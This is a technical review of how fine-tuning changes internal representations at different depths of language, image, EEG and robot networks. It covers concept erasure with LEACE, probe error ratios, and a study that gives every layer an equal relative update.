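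The result also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could for the figures above. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, as in BERT's pretraining, erasing information about phrase starts and phrase ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, while erasing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points.

### How LEACE works

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived a formula for removing a feature from a layer so that no linear classifier can detect it, while changing the activations as little as possible. For a feature with two values, the condition is that the average activation must be the same for both. Let δ be the difference between the two averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, assumed invertible. The general formula, as given in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026),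 then simplifies to

r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

Each activation vector moves along δ by an amount that depends on how strongly it indicates the feature. This reduces the difference between the two averages from δ to 0. It removes only one direction, whereas repeated erasure removed 36 for another two-valued feature, the start of a phrase.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose the feature is the parity of two random bits. Each bit averages one half whether or not the two differ, so δ is zero and LEACE changes nothing. A network that depended entirely on parity would lose no accuracy, and we would wrongly conclude that it did not use the feature.

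Random controls also do not show that the erased directions have the meaning a researcher assigned to them. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) describes a version of CLIP (a network that links images with text) fine-tuned on charts. Removing 56 directions chosen for their apparent meaning lowered its accuracy by 2.9 points, while removing random ones barely lowered it. But the damage was not specific to the concept for any of the six concepts that could be tested.

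*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) keeps only the feature's directions instead of erasing them. This tests whether the feature is enough for the task, rather than whether the network needs it, as erasure does.

### Testing both networks

The experiments by Elazar et al. and Dobrzeniecka et al. measure how much BERT relies on a feature, but not how fine-tuning changes that reliance. To measure that change, researchers have to run the same test on both the fine-tuned network and its frozen original.

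1. Train a linear classifier for the new task on the frozen network's last layer. This gives the frozen network a task output, and the fine-tuned network already has one.
2. At the same layer of each network, fit an eraser to that network's own activations, and check on held-out inputs that a newly trained probe finds nothing.
3. Run the rest of each network on the altered activations without retraining anything, and record the loss in task accuracy.
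4. Subtract the loss from removing the same number of random directions.
5. Compare the remaining losses, both in points and as a share of each network's accuracy above chance.

Retraining the output classifier after erasure would test whether the task can be solved without the feature, not whether the network relies on it. Later layers may also reconstruct the feature from nonlinear traces, so the test is worth repeating with erasure at every subsequent layer.

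Where matched inputs are available, patching can replace erasure. The experimenter copies activations between two inputs that differ only in the feature, within each network, and counts how often the answer changes. This also works for features such as parity that a linear eraser misses. (Copying activations from one network into the other is a separate technique, which a later section describes.)

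### When the error ratio and the erasure test disagree

Suppose an image network has to classify berries as edible or poisonous, with equal numbers of each. Half the berries are red and half are blue, and colour matches the correct answer for 80% of them. One layer of the frozen network has only one useful coordinate, c, which is +1 for red and −1 for blue but has the wrong sign for a random 20% of images. After fine-tuning, c has the wrong sign for only 5%. The layer also has a new coordinate, t, that always gives the correct answer, and the output classifier uses only t.

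The colour probe's error falls from 20% to 5%, a ratio of 0.25, which suggests that colour has become more important.

The erasure test gives the opposite result. The frozen network's classifier can use only c, so it is right when colour matches the answer and c is correct, or when both fail: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Erasing colour leaves it guessing at 50%, a loss of 18 points. In the fine-tuned network, the LEACE formula replaces t with about 0.88t − 0.59c. This always has the same sign as t, so accuracy stays at 100% and the loss is zero. Fine-tuning has made colour much easier to decode and has eliminated the output classifier's reliance on it. (Earlier layers might still have used colour to compute t, which would require erasing it there.)

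| | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Colour probe error | 20% | 5% |
| Task accuracy | 68% | 100% |
| Task accuracy after erasing colour | 50% | 100% |

The erasure test can also go wrong if the feature is too closely correlated with the answer. Suppose colour matches the answer for 95% of the berries. LEACE now replaces t with 0.5t − 0.5c, which is zero for the 90.5% of images where t and c agree. If the classifier guesses on those, its accuracy falls to about 55%. The test would show a loss of 45 points from erasing a feature that the classifier never uses. Restoring the true colour would not expose the mistake, because a retrained classifier could use it to recover almost all the answers.

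One remedy is to fit the eraser on images in which colour and the correct answer are unrelated, as Hermann and Lampinen did when training their probes. The difference between red and blue then lies entirely along c, and the eraser leaves t unchanged. When such images are unavailable, SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also analyses, removes the feature while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label.

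## Probe curves before and after fine-tuning in image, EEG and robot networks

Fine-tuning mostly changes the upper layers of language networks such as BERT. Studies of image, EEG and robot networks report a similar pattern, but part of it depends on how the frozen network's accuracy varies with depth, on the pooling, and on the choice of baseline network.

### Image networks

Odonnat and colleagues probed every layer of ViT-B, a 12-layer vision transformer, before and after fine-tuning. The model was pretrained to sort 14 million photographs into about 21,000 categories. They fine-tuned it separately on four datasets: Flowers102 (102 kinds of flower), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), and two corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images, one with altered contrast and one with heavy speckle noise. Each run lasted 10,000 updates, or 5,000 for Flowers102. They used four learning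 rates and three random seeds, and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation images.

When the new images resembled the pretraining photographs, probes on the frozen network's last layer worked well. The less similar the images were, the more the middle layers outperformed the last one, so accuracy peaked there and then fell. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers on all four datasets.

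The table compares error rates, in per cent, at the output end of the network. The ratios are calculated here.

| Dataset | Frozen, probe on last layer | Frozen, best probe anywhere | Fine-tuned network | Ratio to last layer | Ratio to best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Altered contrast | 17.8 | 15.8 | 2.77 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
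| Speckle noise | 39.9 | 29.4 | 10.42 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

These are rough estimates of the probe error ratio, because the fine-tuned figures are the network's own test errors, not those of a refitted probe. The network also classifies from its summary token, while the probes use an average over image patches. The "best probe anywhere" is the most accurate one across all layers and their modules. Odonnat and colleagues picked it by test accuracy, which makes the frozen network look slightly better than it should.

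Fine-tuning removed the largest share of errors on ordinary CIFAR-10, although accuracy rose by only 7.6 points, compared with 29.5 for speckle noise.

### How a mid-network peak affects the ratio

If the frozen network is most accurate at a middle layer m and the fine-tuned one at the last layer L, the error ratio must fall between them:

R(L) / R(m) = [e_tuned(L) / e_tuned(m)] × [e_frozen(m) / e_frozen(L)].

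Both factors are below 1. The first measures how much the fine-tuned network improves from layer m to layer L, and the second measures how much the frozen network gets worse over the same layers.

Suppose the frozen error rises from 30% at layer 8 to 40% at layer 12, while the fine-tuned error falls from 20% to 10%. The ratio of fine-tuned to frozen error then falls from 0.67 to 0.25. If the frozen error had stayed at 30%, the ratio would have fallen only to 0.33. On a log scale, the rise in frozen error accounts for 29% of the drop.

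A low ratio in the last layers therefore partly reflects fine-tuning undoing a drop in probe performance between the frozen network's middle and last layers. Also reporting the ratio to the frozen network's best layer shows this effect. In the table, using the best layer raises the ratio for speckle noise from 0.26 to 0.35 but hardly changes the ratio for CIFAR-10.

It is less certain that the peak moves because the data differ from the pretraining data. Odonnat and colleagues ordered the four datasets by the fine-tuned network's accuracy, as a stand-in for how far each differs from the pretraining photographs. But speckle noise would make images harder to classify whatever the network had seen before. Better evidence comes from their experiment with 15 pretrained networks, in which they trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones. The more severe the corruption,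 the earlier the best layer was. Since the objects in the pictures were the same, differences in subject matter can't explain the trend. But the shift was between the probe's training and test images, which isn't quite the same as a shift between pretraining and new data.

### EEG networks

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) tested six networks pretrained on large collections of EEG recordings and probed the two best, NeuroRVQ and REVE, block by block (a block is a transformer layer). NeuroRVQ has 12 blocks and 5.9 million parameters, and REVE has 22 blocks and 69 million parameters.

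The four tasks were to tell apart four kinds of movement, tell apart two kinds of imagined movement, detect whether a visual stimulus had evoked a brain response called the P300, and detect whether the person's eyes were open or closed. Scores are balanced accuracies, which average accuracy across classes so that common classes don't dominate.

Širca and colleagues divided the participants into ten groups and held out each group in turn, using the same splits to train the networks and the probes. People's recordings differ considerably, so if fine-tuning had included the people on whom the probes were later tested, the fine-tuned network would have had an unfair advantage over the frozen one.

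With the tokens averaged, the frozen and fine-tuned curves were close in the early blocks and tended to separate in the middle to late ones. The depth varied by task, and REVE's curves hardly separated for the task of telling open from closed eyes. In NeuroRVQ, attention patterns also diverged, around block 5 for three of the tasks and block 8 for the eyes task. In REVE, they diverged at depths ranging from block 4 for the P300 to block 16 for movement. In BERT-large, by contrast, attention changed mainly in the last layers.

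The agreement between the early blocks is weaker evidence than it appears that fine-tuning left their activations unchanged, because two curves that both start near chance will coincide either way. The best block of the frozen NeuroRVQ scored 50.0% (chance) on the P300 task with averaged tokens, and 50.9% on imagined movement.

### Probing without averaging

Each token in these networks represents a short stretch of the recording, often from a single electrode. Averaging all the tokens discards where and when a signal occurred. For example, imagining moving the left or right hand mainly affects the signal on the opposite side of the head, and averaging over electrodes can hide which side changed.

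Širca and colleagues therefore repeated the probing with all the tokens joined end to end in one vector. The frozen NeuroRVQ's best block scored 82.2% on the P300, 75.4% on imagined movement and 62.7% on movement, up from 34.9% with averaging. Accuracy peaked early, at the third block for movement and the P300, the fourth for imagined movement and the first for open and closed eyes. By the last block, it had fallen by an average of 23.1% of its peak value.

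REVE peaked later, at the 18th block for movement, the 14th for imagined movement, the ninth for the P300 and the 21st for the eyes task. By the last block, it had lost only 2.0% of its peak accuracy on average. A finding that fine-tuning acts on late blocks could therefore mean different things in the two networks, because NeuroRVQ's late blocks have lost task information that fine-tuning could restore, while REVE's have kept most of it.

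A separate experiment shows how much pooling can change the error ratio. Širca and colleagues put a linear classifier on the last block and trained either the classifier alone (equivalent to probing the frozen network) or the whole network. The table gives balanced error in per cent before and after fine-tuning, with the ratio, calculated for this report, in brackets.

| Task | NeuroRVQ, averaged | NeuroRVQ, joined | REVE, averaged | REVE, joined |
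|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | 72.9 → 31.1 (0.43) | 43.6 → 30.7 (0.70) | 69.1 → 37.4 (0.54) | 45.6 → 30.6 (0.67) |
| Imagined movement | 49.9 → 19.1 (0.38) | 26.1 → 17.8 (0.68) | 49.2 → 20.1 (0.41) | 23.9 → 17.1 (0.72) |
| P300 | 45.8 → 16.2 (0.35) | 23.0 → 16.4 (0.71) | 49.1 → 17.7 (0.36) | 25.1 → 17.4 (0.69) |
| Eyes | 26.4 → 13.9 (0.53) | 17.3 → 14.5 (0.84) | 25.7 → 20.1 (0.78) | 21.0 → 20.1 (0.96) |

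For the P300, fine-tuning appears to remove almost two thirds of the errors with averaging but less than a third without it. Most of this discrepancy comes from the frozen network, because fine-tuning can adapt the tokens to whatever pooling the classifier uses. The averaged and joined columns also describe separately fine-tuned networks, so they don't isolate pooling as a change in the probe alone would. (The figures also differ slightly from the block-by-block results, which come from separately trained probes.)

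Even as early as the third block, a linear probe on the frozen NeuroRVQ network identified the P300 with 82.2% accuracy, close to the 83.6% that the fully fine-tuned network reached with the same pooling.

A probe on joined tokens has far more weights than one on averaged tokens (614,401 versus 2,401 for NeuroRVQ on the eyes task). To check whether size explained the gain, Širca and colleagues repeated the averaged vector until it was as long as the joined one, but this did not reproduce the improvement. This is a weak control because a weighted sum of identical copies is just a weighted sum of the original, so the larger classifier can't represent anything new. The scores on unseen people are better evidence that the gain isn't memorisation. They don't show how much of the gain is due to pretraining, which a random-weights baseline would settle.

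Širca and colleagues also removed the upper blocks and fine-tuned the rest, as Merchant and colleagues did with BERT. NeuroRVQ came close to its full performance with 6 of its 12 blocks, and REVE with 14 of its 22. The late blocks change during fine-tuning, but most of them apparently aren't necessary for these tasks.

The curve rose steadily in the fine-tuned image network, but fine-tuning did not always have this effect. With joined tokens, the fine-tuned NeuroRVQ's accuracy on movement peaked at 65.1% and ended at 58.8%.

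### Robot networks

A vision-language-action network receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, outputs each movement as discrete tokens. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, has the same 32-layer language backbone but outputs continuous numbers. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave both networks the same 50 images from each of four sets of simulated tasks and compared their mean activations by cosine similarity.

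| Backbone layer (numbered from 0) | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970–0.989 |
| 1–15 | above 0.999 |
| 16–28 | 0.997 falling to 0.980 |
| 31 | 0.917–0.938 |

The comparison can't support Grant and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning reshapes the last third of the backbone and leaves the early and middle layers intact, because OpenVLA had already been fine-tuned on the same robot tasks. Any early-layer changes common to both networks wouldn't show up. The results do suggest that switching to continuous movements mainly affects the last layers, with the steepest fall in similarity after layer 28. Four versions of OpenVLA-OFT, each fine-tuned on a different set of tasks, were more alike at the last layer, with similarities of 0.973 to 0.992, so the form of the output seems to matter more there than the choice of tasks.

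Cosine similarity between mean activations also reveals little about probe error. Each image's activations are h = μ + d, where μ is the average over images and d is that image's deviation from it. Averaging over images leaves only μ, while a probe's predictions depend on differences in d, because its bias term can absorb any change in μ. Two networks could therefore have identical averages but quite different probe errors, or similar errors despite different averages. Averaging over tokens within each image would keep some of d, but a large μ could still dominate the similarity.

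Probe scores in networks already fine-tuned for robot control rise and then fall with depth, which is another difference from the image results. In OpenVLA-OFT, a probe for how long a task would take had an R² of 0.845 at layer 0, 0.941 at layer 24 and 0.915 at layer 31. In π0.5, a probe on the vision-language pathway identified the goal with 56.4% accuracy at layer 0, 76.4% at layer 13 and 68.9% at layer 17, the last. An image classifier must output the category, so it makes sense for the category to be most decodable there. A robot network must output movements, so its later layers may no longer need the goal in an easily decodable form.

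Calculating a probe error ratio for robot training would require running the same probes on the vision-language network that OpenVLA was built from, before it learned any robot tasks. Grant and colleagues report that VLA-Trace followed OpenVLA and π0.5 across training checkpoints using a similarity measure, which is closer to what is needed.

### Changes that similarity scores miss in early layers

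The early layers of a fine-tuned network can change even when they respond to ordinary inputs much as before. Merlin and colleagues studied this in a 12-layer vision transformer using invariances, which are changes to an image that barely affect a layer's activations. For each of 500 images, they generated another image that a given layer of the frozen network represented almost identically, then measured how similarly the same layer of the fine-tuned network represented the two. Low similarity means that fine-tuning has made the layer sensitive to differences that barely affected it before. Swapping the two networks measures how many new invariances the layer has learned.

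After fine-tuning from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 classification, the first layers had lost and gained invariances to nearly the same extent as the last ones, but the CKA similarity of the early layers on ordinary images remained close to 1. The changes in invariances were smallest around layer 5. Three other image datasets gave similar results. The early layers did change, but this may make little difference in normal use because the generated images may look nothing like photographs.

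Merlin and colleagues also report that invariances from deep layers of the frozen network move to shallower layers during fine-tuning. For the invariances of frozen layer i, they subtract fine-tuned layer i's score from fine-tuned layer j's. They count a positive result as movement towards the input if j is the earlier layer.

This measure can be positive even when no invariances have moved between layers. Suppose layer 6 of the frozen network already shares the invariances of layer 10 with a score of 0.6. Fine-tuning leaves layer 6 unchanged but reduces layer 10's score from 1 to 0.4. The measure is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, only because layer 10 changed. The "centre of gravity" of linguistic features in BERT and XLNet has the same weakness. A better test of movement is whether layer 6 scores higher after fine-tuning than before. The existing formula for forgetting can measure this if it is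 applied across layers.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

The probes above mostly used the same kind of data as fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explain why other inputs may give different results. They analyse a network with two linear layers. A matrix B turns an input x into features Bx, and a vector v, called the head, turns the features into the output vᵀBx. B comes from pretraining, and v starts at random values or zero.

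Let the rows of X be the training inputs and Y the correct outputs. The squared error is ‖XBᵀv − Y‖², and its gradient with respect to B is

2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, then Xu = 0 and the gradient multiplied by u is also zero, so training never changes the features Bu. Features change only along directions present in the training data. The head also changes, but it applies to all inputs, including those whose features have stayed the same.

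A small example with invented numbers shows the consequences. Inputs have two coordinates, the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has supplied the ideal feature x₁ + x₂. In the training data, x₂ is always zero. If only the head is trained, it settles at 2 and the network is right for every input. If the feature is trained too, with the head starting at zero and very small steps, the feature becomes about 1.60x₁ + x₂ and the head about 1.25. The network is still right when x₂ is zero, since 1.25 × 1.60 = 2. But when x₁ is zero, it outputs 1.25x₂ instead of 2x₂, an error of 37.5%.

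Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with training only the head (a linear probe on the frozen network) on ten pairs of image datasets. In each pair, the test images came either from the same distribution as the training images or from a different one, such as sketches instead of photographs. The table gives average accuracy in per cent and error ratios calculated for this report.

| Test images | Head only | Full fine-tuning | Error ratio |
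|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 83 | 85 | 0.88 |
| Different distribution | 66 | 59 | 1.21 |

Fine-tuning was 2 points better than keeping the pretrained network frozen on familiar data and 7 points worse on unfamiliar data. As the theory predicts, it changed the features of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. Similarly, fine-tuning changed BERT's activations more on MNLI sentence pairs than on Wikipedia sentences. Fine-tuning could still do better on unfamiliar data when the pretrained features were worse or the two distributions were very close.

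Stopping the training early did not solve the problem when the pretrained features were good and the shift was large. Training the head first and then fine-tuning everything worked better. In the example above, a head of 2 already fits the training data, so fine-tuning has no error to correct and leaves the feature unchanged. On the ten datasets, this method scored 1 point higher than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar images and 10 points higher on unfamiliar ones, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less.

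The gradient argument also applies to each layer's weight matrix in a deep network, with the activations entering that layer in place of the inputs. Unfamiliar images will rarely produce activations perpendicular to all the training activations, so their features should still change, but less than those of training images. The theory covers only one layer of features, so it can't be used to predict which depth changes most.

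The 7-point loss doesn't show that the features of unfamiliar images had become less informative. In the example, a refitted probe would recover the correct output perfectly from inputs with only x₂, because their feature is unchanged and only the head is wrong. It would also be perfect on inputs with only x₁. The distortion would appear only for inputs that vary in both coordinates. If the coordinates varied independently with equal variance, the refitted probe's R² would be about 0.95, compared with 1 for the frozen feature. Probing both networks with labelled data from the new distribution would therefore help distinguish a distorted feature from a head that no longer suits it.

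The same ambiguity appears in recent work on robots. Huang and colleagues report that a fine-tuned π0.5 fails on a physical robot when someone moves the objects, and they attribute the failure to drift in the part of the network that processes images. Grant and colleagues instead place the fault later, in the layers that generate movements, because their probes still decode relevant information with over 99% accuracy. But the probe with that accuracy identified which type of instruction the robot had received. Testing Huang and colleagues' explanation would require probing π0.5 before and after fine-tuning for the positions of the moved objects.

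## Why late layers change most in 240 controlled fine-tuning runs

In most of the networks described so far, fine-tuning changed the late layers most. Those layers are closest to the loss, the measure of error that drives training, so they may change most simply because training alters their weights more. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) tested this explanation by making the weight updates the same relative size at every layer.

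### Measuring change at seven depths

The study covers 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 language networks with roughly 0.1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Thirteen are transformers, and the other two, Mamba and RWKV, process text without attention. All runs used Wikipedia text, but their training objectives varied. Some continued the network's pretraining objective of predicting masked words or the next word, and others trained the network to fill in longer masked spans. Two further objectives, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, which Billa calls contrastive, train a network to give two versions of the same sentence similar vectors. SimCSE also keeps the vectors of different sentences distinct, while Barlow Twins keeps different features distinct.

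Billa ran the same 290 inputs through each network before and after fine-tuning, averaged the activations over tokens, and compared them at relative depths of 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 and 1.00. The main measure was Procrustes distance, which here runs from 0 (identical apart from rotation and overall scale) to √2, or about 1.41 (unrelated). Billa then fitted a straight line to the seven distances. A positive slope means change tends to increase towards the output.

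For BERT-base trained further on masked words, the distances were 0.066, 0.098, 0.113, 0.151, 0.205, 0.243 and 0.330, giving a slope of 0.265. Slopes were positive in 189 of the 190 runs that used ordinary updates on the nine smaller networks, and in all 12 such runs on the six larger ones. OPT's slope for next-word prediction stayed between 0.18 and 0.22 across network sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

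The count of 189 slightly overstates the evidence, because two of the five training conditions favour the upper layers by design. One freezes the bottom half of the network, and the other lowers the learning rate by 5% for each layer further from the output. Without these two conditions, the slope was positive in 113 of 114 runs, so the result doesn't depend on them.

The slope can be positive even when the middle layers changed most. When Billa trained Pythia-160M with SimCSE, the distance was 0.13 at depth 0.10, about 1.17 through the middle of the network, and 0.57 at the end. The slope was still 0.42, mainly because the earliest layers had changed so little.

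The slope also depended on the objective. Before any fine-tuning, Billa measured how far each new objective was from the pretraining objective by comparing the gradients the two sent into the last layer. In eight of the nine smaller networks, more distant objectives tended to produce steeper slopes. This may help explain why fine-tuning BERT on different tasks changed its layers by different amounts.

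Gradient distance explained only part of the pattern. The steepest slopes in BERT-base came from judging whether two sentences were consecutive, a task from BERT's pretraining. The pretrained network answered "consecutive" for 88% of Billa's sentence pairs, although only half were. Billa suggests that correcting this bias sent an unusually consistent signal into the last layers.

### Giving every layer the same relative update

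The usual explanation for the slope is that late layers receive larger gradients and therefore larger updates. AdamW, the optimiser in all of these runs, weakens that link by dividing each weight's update by a running average of its recent gradient size. Updates can still differ in size between layers, for example because they shrink where the gradient keeps changing direction. Billa's equal-step control removes differences in relative update size, whatever their cause.

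After each AdamW update, the control takes all the weights W in a layer and the proposed change ΔW, and computes

W_new = W + (0.001 · ‖W‖ / ‖ΔW‖) · ΔW,

where ‖·‖ is the length of the vector containing all the layer's weights or changes. Every layer therefore moves by 0.1% of its weight norm, in the direction AdamW chose.

The following example, with invented numbers, gives two layers only two weights each.

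| | Layer 2 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (3, 4) | (6, 8) |
| Length of weights | 5 | 10 |
| AdamW's proposed change | (0.0006, 0.0008) | (0.03, −0.04) |
| Length of change | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Change relative to weights | 0.0002 | 0.005 |
| Multiply change by | 5 | 0.2 |
| Rescaled change | (0.003, 0.004) | (0.006, −0.008) |
| New weights | (3.003, 4.004) | (6.006, 7.992) |

Before rescaling, layer 11's relative update was 25 times as large as layer 2's. After rescaling, both are 0.001 per step. If layer 11's activations still change more than layer 2's over thousands of these steps, larger relative updates can't be the reason.

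Billa applied the control to five transformers. The table gives the slope with ordinary updates, then with equal steps.

| Network | Blocks | Word prediction | Span filling | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 → 0.238 | 0.234 → 0.239 | 0.546 → 0.668 | 0.639 → 0.666 |
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.208 → 0.296 | 0.187 → 0.385 | 0.332 → −0.233 | 0.304 → 0.348 |
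| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 → 0.605 | 0.438 → 0.595 | 0.849 → −0.006 | 0.648 → 0.384 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.131 → 0.000 | 0.179 → 0.018 | 0.418 → −0.106 | 0.283 → −0.236 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 → 0.160 | 0.314 → 0.162 | 0.397 → −0.146 | 0.278 → −0.159 |

The slope survived in 10 of 12 cases for networks with sequential blocks and, by Billa's count, in 2 of 8 for networks with parallel blocks. Billa counts Pythia's slope of 0.018 for span filling as a collapse in the second total, but as a survival when reporting that slopes survived in 7 of 8 cases for word prediction and span filling in the four networks that read left to right. A slope so close to zero could reasonably be counted either way, but it should be counted the same way in both totals.

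### How much of the slope survived

These slopes overstate how much of the original pattern remained, because the equal-step runs changed the activations more overall. Billa chose the value 0.001 to make the total change comparable, but in BERT's masked-word run, the distance rose from 0.066 to 0.292 at depth 0.10 and from 0.330 to 0.512 at the last layer. The slope hardly changed, even though the last layer moved 5 times as far as the early one with ordinary updates and only 1.8 times as far with equal steps.

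For word prediction, the same ratio, calculated here from Billa's distances, fell in all five networks. It went from about 40 to 4 in OPT, from 10 to 4 in GPT-2, from 2.4 to 1.3 in Pythia and from 2.8 to 1.3 in CodeGen. In OPT and GPT-2, the control made the slope steeper but still made the change more even across depth in relative terms. Update size therefore seems to account for a good part of the pattern in sequential networks too.

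The remaining difference may not come from anything special about late layers, because each layer's activations include the changes made by the layers below. Suppose 12 layers each add a change of the same size to the residual stream, in unrelated directions, while the stream's overall size stays constant. The total change grows with the square root of the number of layers, so it is about 3.5 times as large after layer 12 as after layer 1. We would therefore expect a roughly similar positive slope even if every layer contributed equally. Restoring the pretrained weights of one layer at a time, as Hao and colleagues did with BERT-large, would help separate a layer's own contribution from the changes made below it.

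With equal updates, Pythia-160M is the surprising case. Its slope for next-word prediction was zero, but the distances peaked in the middle of the network. They rose from 0.37 at depth 0.10 to 0.96 at depth 0.40, then fell to 0.48, half the peak, at the last layer.

### Sequential and parallel blocks

In a sequential block, the feedforward module F works on the result of the attention module A. Leaving out normalisation, the block turns its input x into

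u = x + A(x), then output = u + F(u).

In a parallel block, both modules read the same input:

output = x + A(x) + F(x).

Engineers adopted the parallel design mainly for speed. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) explains that the design halves one kind of communication between chips and combines several matrix multiplications into larger, more efficient ones. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes the version that Pythia uses, and cites an earlier project in which parallel blocks raised training throughput by 15% with similar losses early in training.

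If fine-tuning changes the output of attention by a small amount a, a parallel block's output also changes by a. A sequential block's output changes by a + F(u + a) − F(u), where F is the feedforward module and u is its input before the change, because the feedforward module also responds to the change. In a parallel network, no feedforward module responds until the next block. Changes therefore have more opportunities to compound in a sequential network, though the feedforward module could also cancel part of them.

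In a related explanation that Billa calls heuristic, sequential blocks push adaptation towards the final layer, while parallel blocks let information travel more directly across depth. The networks also differ in their pretraining data and tokenisers, so showing that the blocks cause the difference would require training networks that are identical except for block type.

The difference reversed in larger networks, where Pythia, the parallel network, had the steeper slope. For next-word prediction with equal steps, Pythia's slope rose from zero at 160 million parameters to +0.265 at 1.4 billion, while OPT's fell from +0.296 at 125 million to +0.099 at 1.3 billion. Billa matched the batch size and number of updates across scales, but each figure comes from a single run, so it's hard to tell how much of the reversal is due to size.

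### Why contrastive objectives behave differently

Word-prediction objectives give a network feedback at many positions in a sentence. SimCSE and Barlow Twins, as Billa set them up for the left-to-right networks, use only the last token's vector. According to Billa, this training sends almost no gradient to the early layers of those networks. The early layers hardly change under ordinary training.

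The equal-step rule still moves each early layer by 0.1% of its weight norm. If AdamW had computed a change of length 0.000005 for layer 2 in the example above, the rule would multiply it by 1,000. When the gradient is that weak, much of the change may be noise, which the rule amplifies along with any signal.

OPT's distances after SimCSE training fit this explanation. With ordinary updates, they were between 0.008 and 0.060 at the first six depths and 0.485 at the last. With equal steps, they were 0.786 at the last depth and between 1.12 and 1.19 at the first six, not far from the maximum of 1.41. The slope is therefore negative because the control disrupted the early layers almost completely, which does not show that they would normally play a larger part in contrastive training.

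BERT's contrastive slopes stayed positive, but its layers were heavily disrupted. After SimCSE training with equal steps, every distance from depth 0.25 onwards was above 1. Excluding the lower value at depth 0.10 reduces the slope from 0.67 to 0.34.

### How much of the change is in the last layer

Billa also calculated each of the seven depths' share of the total change, measured as 1 − CKA. An even spread would give each depth 14%. Averaged over objectives and ordinary training conditions, the last layer accounted for 41% in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia-160M and 98% in GPT-2. The figures were 100% for OPT and 69% for Mamba.

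Part of this concentration comes from the choice of measure. For small changes, Procrustes distance grows in proportion to the change, while 1 − CKA grows with the square of the change. If one layer changes by 0.1 and another by 0.2, the second accounts for 67% of the total under Procrustes distance but about 80% under 1 − CKA. The table compares the two measures for single word-prediction runs, with shares calculated here from Billa's results.

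| Network | Last layer's share, 1 − CKA | Last layer's share, Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 44% | 27% |
| Pythia-160M | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-2 medium | 99% | 62% |
| OPT-125M | 100% | 56% |

The last layer of the two sequential left-to-right networks still accounts for over half the change when measured by Procrustes distance, so the difference between architectures is real. But virtually all of GPT-2's change is in its last layer only when measured by CKA, which largely ignores changes in low-variance directions.

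The runs behind Pythia's 47% average also varied widely. The last layer's share was only 7% in the SimCSE run where the middle layers changed most, compared with 59% for next-word prediction.

### What a large change means for a probe

None of these measures shows how well a probe would do. An invertible linear change to a layer leaves the error ratio of an unregularised refitted probe at 1, as derived earlier, but every linear change except rotation and overall scaling counts as movement under Procrustes distance.

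Stretching one of a layer's two coordinates tenfold, as in the earlier example, gives a Procrustes distance of 0.67, even though every such probe does as well as before. That distance is twice the change in BERT's last layer after masked-word training and about the same as its change after SimCSE training.

Harvey and colleagues found that when a layer's variance lies in only a few directions, similar linear readouts also imply a small Procrustes distance, so a large distance shows that the best readouts have changed. But their result concerns readouts in general, so the error for one particular feature, such as verb tense, could still be the same.

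A similarity score close to 1 is no more conclusive. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) compared activations in Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, before and after fine-tuning it separately on four tasks. One analysis suggested that training barely disturbed the model's geometry, but Chopra calls that analysis "naive". A small overall change can include the loss of a whole feature, as with the low-variance coordinate in the earlier CKA example.

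Billa's study also leaves out the main methods for turning a language model into a chat assistant, which are instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) and training on human preferences. Billa applied equal steps only to transformers of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and to those above 350 million only when training them on next-word prediction. The control also equalises the size of weight changes but not their effect, since a 0.1% change to one layer's weights may matter far more to the output than a 0.1% change to another's.

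### Do the layers that change most produce the answer?

Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned each of four models, ranging from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Llama-2-7B, on two datasets per task. Similarity between the original and fine-tuned activations fell most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where CKA was between 0.7 and 0.9. The most important layers often differed from those that fine-tuning had changed most.

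They scored a connection between two components by masking the key information in the input, measuring how much the sender's contribution changed, and multiplying that change by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer. If masking changes the contribution by 0.5 and each unit of change shifts that preference by 2, the estimated effect is 1.

When the researchers switched off all but the 400 highest-scoring connections, at least 90% of performance remained. On three of the datasets, disrupting those 400 reduced performance by 79% to 86%, but disrupting 400 random connections also caused large drops, of 44% to 67%.

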